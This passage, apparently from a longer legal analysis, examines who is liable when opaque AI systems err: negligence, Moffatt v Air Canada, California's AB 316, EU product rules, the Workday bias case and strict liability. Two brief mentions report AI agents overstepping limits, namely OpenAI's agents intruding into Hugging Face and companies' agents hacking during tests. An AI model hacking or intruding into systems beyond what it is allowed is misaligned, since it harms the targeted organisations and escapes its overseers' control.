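That risk may be acceptable for acne cream and much less acceptable for diabetes drugs. Before Utah loosens the review of either system, it could add some invented records containing known mistakes to the doctors' files and see how many of the mistakes they find.

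## How the law assigns liability when no one can say why a system erred

When reviewers miss an error, the person it injures may sue, but claimants normally have to prove what went wrong. Suppose the first person harmed by the hospital emergency model that underrates patients with dictated notes is a man with a burst appendix, who waits five hours and nearly dies. He sues before anyone has connected the bad rankings with the dictation software. Everyone accepts that the model ranked him far too low and that the delay made him much sicker, but nobody can explain the ranking.

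A claimant's chances of winning depend heavily on which law they use. Some laws require them to connect the error to somebody's carelessness, which they may be unable to do. Others let them win without showing that anyone was careless.

### Negligence

To win a negligence claim, a claimant has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and was careless, and that the carelessness caused a foreseeable kind of harm. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which publishes guidance on how English law applies to new technology, issued a statement on harm from AI. The statement doesn't bind judges, but they have decided very few such cases. Whittaker, a member of the Taskforce's expert group, writes in the summary *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that the Taskforce believes existing law can cope.

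Opacity makes most of the claim little harder to prove. A hospital clearly owes its patients a duty of care. The Taskforce thinks the developer of a narrowly targeted application, such as the vendor here, is also likely to be liable if it was careless. The developer of the general-purpose model it is built on usually won't be liable for uses it could not foresee. Injury from delay is a foreseeable result of a bad ranking, even if nobody foresaw the trouble with dictated notes. Judges can assess carelessness from test records and emails.

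Causation is harder, because the man has to prove two links. The hospital's records show that the low ranking caused the delay, but he also has to show that someone's carelessness caused the low ranking. Suppose the vendor skipped a fifth of its planned tests. Under the usual "but for" test, he must show that he would probably have escaped injury if the vendor had run them. The skipped tests might well have exposed the fault if they included dictated notes, but they would have missed it if they contained only more typed notes. He can't tell which tests mattered until somebody knows why the model underrated him.

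According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), the Taskforce accepts that opacity can make causation difficult to prove, but considers the difficulties "neither more severe nor different in kind" than those in other fields. English judges sometimes relax the "but for" test. When several careless parties have contributed to one injury, a claimant may need to show only that each made a material contribution. In *Fairchild*, people with an asbestos disease could not tell which employer's dust had caused it, and the judges let them sue any employer who had materially increased the risk.

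These rules would help the man if he knew that both the vendor and the hospital had carelessly contributed to the bad ranking, but they help him much less when he can't show that the skipped tests contributed to it. He could argue that skipping tests increased the risk, as the asbestos dust did, but judges have kept that exception narrow. The Taskforce seems too confident on this point.

Judges can also infer carelessness from an accident itself. In an English case of 1863, a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse onto a man in the street, and the judges expected the warehouse owner to explain how this could have happened without negligence. This inference is reasonable only if careful people rarely have such accidents. Even carefully tested models make some mistakes, so one bad ranking is weak evidence of carelessness.

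English law gives the man a better route to compensation because he is a hospital patient, and hospitals owe patients a duty of safe treatment that they can't delegate. The Taskforce concluded that anyone who owes such a duty is likely to be liable when AI causes the harm, even if the decision to use AI wasn't negligent. *New tech old law part 2* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) says the hospital could then ask the developer to contribute. Without the hospital's duty, replacing nurses with software could have left patients worse off. A hospital is liable for a nurse's careless mistake even if its managers did nothing wrong, but this rule, called vicarious liability, doesn't cover a model because a model isn't a legal person.

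The hospital can't necessarily escape these risks by going back to nurses. The Taskforce thinks professionals could be negligent for failing to use AI when a competent colleague would have.

### The airline that blamed its chatbot

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It replied that people who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied for the reduced fare within that period. Air Canada refused the request because another page of its website ruled out applications after travel.

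Air Canada argued before the Civil Resolution Tribunal in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) that it was not liable for what its agents or representatives said, including a chatbot. The tribunal member took this to suggest that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was just part of the website, that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. He ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

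Air Canada didn't tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used, and the tribunal member didn't need to know, because he could see that the answer was wrong by comparing it with the airline's policy. He also found the airline careless without naming any precaution it should have taken, which comes close to making a company liable for every false statement on its website.

This was a small claim in British Columbia, and the decision doesn't bind other courts. But the Taskforce similarly concludes that in English law a company will generally be liable for negligent misstatements if it presents a chatbot as speaking for it. The hospital patient would find the reasoning harder to use, because a hospital doesn't know how urgent a patient's case is until someone has assessed him, whereas an airline already knows its refund policy.

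### What California's AB 316 rules out

California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, known as AB 316 and in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used AI from arguing as a defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability, raise any other defence, and offer evidence that somebody else was at fault.

If the patient sued in California, AB 316 would bar the vendor from arguing that the model had misjudged him on its own. The vendor could still argue that nobody could have foreseen a problem with dictated notes, or that the hospital should have mentioned its dictation software. Matthias's argument for responsibility gaps relied on both autonomy and lack of foresight, and AB 316 excludes only the appeal to autonomy. The patient would also still have to prove carelessness and causation. Baker Botts, a law firm,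 fairly calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". Connecticut has barred employers since October 2026 from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026).

A Congressional Internet Caucus panel in October 2026 also discussed autonomy, including the intrusion by OpenAI's agents into Hugging Face. Aaron Rieke, a former Federal Trade Commission official, told the panel that "the lawyers aren't coming for the model; they're coming for your company" (Keith 2026, *Panel*). He thought negligence, product liability and the ban on unfair or deceptive business practices could all apply.

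The panelists expected more difficulty when a user deliberately tells an agent to do wrong, when several parties have modified an open-source model, or when nobody intended what the agent did. They also warned against assuming that a developer had criminal intent just because its agent broke the law. Criminal liability usually requires a particular state of mind, and recklessness is sometimes enough. Negligence doesn't require intent to harm, so a civil claim is still possible when an agent acts unexpectedly.

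### The EU's new rules on defective products

European law goes much further by making manufacturers of defective products pay whether or not they were careless. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces rules from 1985, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. It treats software as a product and AI developers as manufacturers, according to DataGuidance's *EU*. The new rules cover products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026, while products already on the market stay under the old rules. The original text said "after 9 December", which would have left products released on that day under neither law, but a correction in May 2026 fixed this.

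The patient would have to prove that the model was defective, that he suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Once he presents enough evidence to make his claim plausible, the vendor has to disclose relevant evidence. A judge can require the vendor to present it in an understandable form, while protecting trade secrets. If the vendor's files contain complaints from other hospitals about dictated notes, those complaints may show why the model erred.

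Disclosure can end secrecy, but it can't explain a model that the vendor doesn't understand either. The directive therefore also tells judges to presume some of what the patient can't prove:

| What has happened | What the judge presumes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence | The product was defective | The vendor withholds its test records |
| The product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent such damage | The product was defective | The model lacks a safeguard that the law requires |
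| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage | The product was defective | The model ranks every patient last |
| The product was defective and the damage is typical of the defect | The defect caused the damage | A model that underrates urgent cases delays a patient, who gets sicker |
| Proof is excessively difficult, and a defect or causal link is likely | A defect, a causal link, or both | Experts can't explain the ranking, but other evidence points to a fault |

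The presumption in the last row matters most when no one can say why a system erred. Besides technical complexity, it requires the patient to show that a defect or a causal link is likely, perhaps by proving that the model repeatedly ranked him near the bottom when experts reran it with his notes. "Likely" presumably means something less than proof, or the presumption would be pointless. It may make little difference in countries such as Ireland, where judges already decide civil cases on the balance of probabilities. It could help a German patient more, because German judges normally have to be convinced that a fact is true.

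The vendor can rebut any of these presumptions. Suppose the model ranks one patient in 500 dangerously low, while nurses do so for one in 200. The vendor will argue that a model safer than the nurses isn't defective. The patient can reply that people are entitled to expect an emergency model to recognise a burst appendix. The directive also requires judges to consider whether a product meant to prevent harm failed to do so, and the patient can argue that the model is such a product. Judges will have to decide whether a model with a good average record can be defective because of how it treats one kind of patient.

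Vendors also have a defence if scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. This does not excuse every opaque model. The vendor could have discovered the problem with dictated notes, for example, by testing the system on some. The defence is stronger for a fault that appears only with a rare combination of symptoms. It should weaken as interpretability improves, because it depends on what anyone could have discovered rather than on what this vendor knew. Member states can also exclude the defence for certain products.

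The directive leaves two large gaps. It covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not discrimination or a refused loan. It also makes only manufacturers liable, which leaves out most deployers. The hospital would count as a manufacturer if it built the model for its own use. It could also count as one if its retraining changed the vendor's model substantially enough to create new risks.

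The European Commission proposed another law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022 but later withdrew it. It would have addressed part of the second gap by letting judges presume, under certain conditions, that a defendant's carelessness had caused an AI system's output, which is the link the patient can't prove in negligence. Without it, claims against careless deployers still depend on each country's own rules of proof.

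An English patient gets less help from product law. The Taskforce thinks software on its own is unlikely to count as "goods" under the UK's Consumer Protection Act 1987. A fault in a robot's software could therefore lead to strict liability, while the same fault in a hospital's ranking software would not. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, plans to review the Act.

### Discrimination without an explanation

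Discrimination law can help people who have lost a job or a loan but suffered no injury. A claim that an employer discriminated on purpose requires evidence of intent, which is hard to find if the model learned to discriminate without anyone meaning it to. But a claimant can also challenge a practice for its unequal effects, which American lawyers call disparate impact and British lawyers call indirect discrimination. Loan applicants could bring such a claim under Regulation B until it lost its effects test.

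In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), ethnic minority and older civil servants had failed a promotion test far more often than others, and nobody knew why. The UK Supreme Court held that the claimants didn't have to explain the difference. The employer could still try to justify the test, or show that a particular candidate had failed for some other reason, such as not preparing. By the same reasoning, an opaque model's outputs could be enough to start a claim. If nurses usually dictate notes for patients who need an interpreter, the man with the burst appendix could compare those patients' waiting times with everyone else's.

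The largest American test of this approach is Derek Mobley's case against Workday, whose software many employers use to screen applicants. Mobley is a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and got none. He sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection at 1:50 a.m.

In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California held that a vendor can be liable as an employer's agent if the employer has delegated one of its traditional tasks to the vendor, such as rejecting applicants. Workday had argued that it was only a software vendor. Lin asked it about a hypothetical vendor that knows its tool rejects everyone from historically Black colleges and sells it to employers who don't know. The employers would lack the knowledge needed for intentional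 discrimination, so if the law didn't reach the vendor, no one would be liable for that discrimination.

Judge Lin let the disparate impact claims proceed because Mobley's many rejections and their timing made them plausible. She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination because even if Workday knew its tools had unequal effects, that would not prove it intended them. She was ruling on Mobley's allegations, and nobody has yet proved that the software discriminated.

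To prove that an AI feature contributed to a disparity in hiring, the plaintiffs need data more than an explanation of the model. Suppose an employer interviewed 20 per cent of applicants over 40 and 25 per cent of younger ones before turning on the feature, and 10 and 24 per cent afterwards. The gap grew from 5 points to 14, which would be good evidence that the feature had contributed, provided the jobs and applicants hadn't changed much.

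In May 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler made it harder for the plaintiffs to get such evidence. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, she ruled that attorney-client privilege protected Workday's bias-testing data because its lawyers had selected the data to give legal advice. Some of Workday's customers had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday for applicants' data, but she refused to make Workday produce it because the company had no right to obtain the data from its customers on demand.

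No court seems to have decided a case in 2026 on the ground that nobody could understand a model, and this ruling probably comes closest. But it concerned secrecy, the first of Burrell's kinds of opacity. Workday knows the results of its bias tests, and it can say publicly that it runs them without showing the plaintiffs the results. Maatman and his colleagues advise companies to run such tests under their lawyers' direction to preserve the privilege. This is sensible legal advice, but it lets companies hide the evidence that would make them accountable.

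Workday's latest arguments are also about evidence. On 10 November 2026 it opposed the plaintiffs' request to sue on behalf of potentially millions of applicants, and asked Judge Lin to break up a group of more than 15,000 people suing over age discrimination. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that Workday says there is no evidence its AI features scored most of these people. The plaintiffs' expert gave no opinion on causation and did not analyse age, which was missing from the data the plaintiffs obtained. Workday also says that 112 employers had turned on a disputed feature and nearly 500 hadn't, and that applicants describe the same rejections and silence from both groups.

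That comparison would be a serious problem for the plaintiffs if complete data confirmed it, but applicants' own accounts aren't enough to show whether it is accurate. Judge Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

Even the right to sue over unequal results is in dispute. HR Dive reports that two federal appeals courts have held that job applicants cannot sue on this basis under the age discrimination law. Judge Lin disagrees, and in July 2026 she refused to let Workday appeal immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop enforcing civil rights laws on the basis of unequal results (Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*). Private plaintiffs such as Mobley can still sue on that basis.

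### Duties that apply before anyone is hurt

Regulators can act without proof from an injured person. Article 26 of the EU's AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to follow the developer's instructions, assign oversight to trained people with the necessary authority, and monitor how the system works. They must keep its logs for at least six months, suspend use if they find a serious risk, and report serious incidents. In many cases, deployers must also tell people that they are using such a system to make decisions about them.

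The hospital's model would be high-risk, because the Act's list includes systems that rank emergency patients. Article 26 also requires deployers to ensure that the input data they control are relevant and sufficiently representative. The hospital chose the dictation software, which the vendor may never have heard of. An inspector who didn't know why the model had failed could still ask whether anyone had checked that it could read the software's output.

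The EU has postponed these and other duties until 2 December 2027 for the uses on that list and until 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. The delay also affects compensation. Under the product liability directive, a judge presumes a product is defective when it breaks mandatory safety rules, but the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems won't be mandatory for another year.

The Commission can already enforce the Act's separate rules for developers of general-purpose models. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. Both companies have disclosed hacking by their agents during tests, though some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers such tests. Any fines would not go to the organisations the companies harmed.

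### Dividing liability between developer and deployer

The vendor knows which records it used to train and test the model, and it can find out whether other hospitals have complained. The hospital knows its patients, its software and how its staff use the rankings. Both can test the model, but only the hospital can easily test it on the hospital's own notes, and usually only the vendor can retrain it. Some systems involve many more organisations. According to Mondaq, an AI incident can involve a foundation model, an agent built on it, a cloud platform and a customer's own code.

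A sensible rule would hold each party responsible for what it could have discovered and prevented. The Taskforce's statement partly follows this rule. The more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable, according to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*. A developer that keeps supplying updates may also take on a duty of care, as A&O Shearman's *AI liability* notes. Under the EU directive, a manufacturer remains liable for defects that its updates introduce.

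Suppliers and customers use warranties, indemnities and liability caps in their contracts to share the risk, as Ashurst explains. Suppose the hospital's contract caps the vendor's liability at €100,000 and the patient wins €1 million from the hospital. The hospital bears €900,000, even if the vendor was entirely at fault. If the patient instead sues the vendor under the EU directive, the cap doesn't reduce what he receives. But the directive protects only the injured person, so the vendor might still recover the money from the hospital under an indemnity clause.

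Contracts also determine who has the evidence. According to CDF Labor Law (2026), Judge Beeler found that Workday didn't control the applicants' records, because its standard contract gives customers ownership of their data. Before signing, a hospital should therefore insist on access to the vendor's test records and a promise to preserve the version of the model that ranked each patient.

Deployers can't check everything, so they have to rely on some of what developers tell them. Whittaker says professionals may be negligent if they choose an unsuitable model, skip proper checks on it or fail to validate its outputs. The hospital could reasonably rely on a specific statement about something only the vendor could know, such as which hospitals supplied the training records. A general claim such as "clinically validated on 40,000 patients" is not enough, as in the pregnant woman's case. No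 assurance justifies continuing to rely on the system once the hospital's own weekly checks have turned up bad rankings.

### Strict liability and compulsory insurance

Someone who is strictly liable for a harm has to pay for it even if they took every reasonable precaution. The main argument for applying this rule to opaque systems is that a fault rule rewards developers when nobody can trace their mistakes. Suppose a developer could spend €200,000 on tests that would prevent two injuries costing €250,000 each. If only one claimant in ten wins because causation is hard to prove, the developer can expect to pay €50,000 in compensation, so skipping the tests would save it €150,000 overall. Under strict liability it would expect to pay €500,000, so it would run the tests.

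Critics object that strict liability discourages useful innovation. If the model caused 10 injuries a year but prevented 30 that nurses would have caused, and each injury cost €250,000, the vendor would owe €2.5 million, while patients and hospitals would benefit from the €7.5 million saved. A small company might abandon the product, and more patients would then get hurt.

Supporters of strict liability can reply that the ten injuries cost the same whoever pays for them, and that a fault rule often leaves patients with the cost. The vendor can also raise its price, and hospitals should be willing to pay more for a model that prevents so many injuries. This reply holds only if hospitals also pay for the injuries that nurses cause. Hospitals often pay only when a nurse was careless, so strict liability for the model alone would give them a reason to prefer nurses even when the model is safer.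 Holding hospitals strictly liable for injuries caused by either would remove that reason, but it would be expensive. The EU compromises by keeping strict liability but excusing defects that nobody could have discovered.

Strict liability is also worth little to a patient if the company that owes him money is bankrupt. Compulsory insurance deals with this and can spare him the argument over what caused the error. Under a British law of 2018, if an insured automated car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim, who doesn't have to show why the software failed. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible.

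For catastrophes, the Congressional Internet Caucus panel discussed a proposal based on the Price-Anderson Act, which governs liability for American nuclear plants. Operators must carry insurance and contribute to a shared fund if the damages from a major accident exceed that insurance, and the Act caps what they owe. The panelists noted that AI risks would be hard to price, because the technology changes quickly and different companies' systems may share the same weaknesses.

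Shared weaknesses are a serious problem for insurers. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each have a 1 per cent chance a year of a €1 million claim. If the risks are independent, an insurer can expect about ten claims a year, and the total will exceed 20 less than once in 500 years. If all the hospitals use the same model and a single fault would affect them all, there is a 1 per cent chance of 1,000 claims in the same year. The average cost is still €10 million a year, but the insurer needs access to €1 billion instead of about €20 million.

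An insurer could limit this risk by covering hospitals that use different models, though the models might still share training data or a foundation model. It could also cap its cover and leave the government to pay for the worst disasters. But a developer that knows the government will pay has less reason to prevent those disasters, so a cap would need to come with enforced safety rules.
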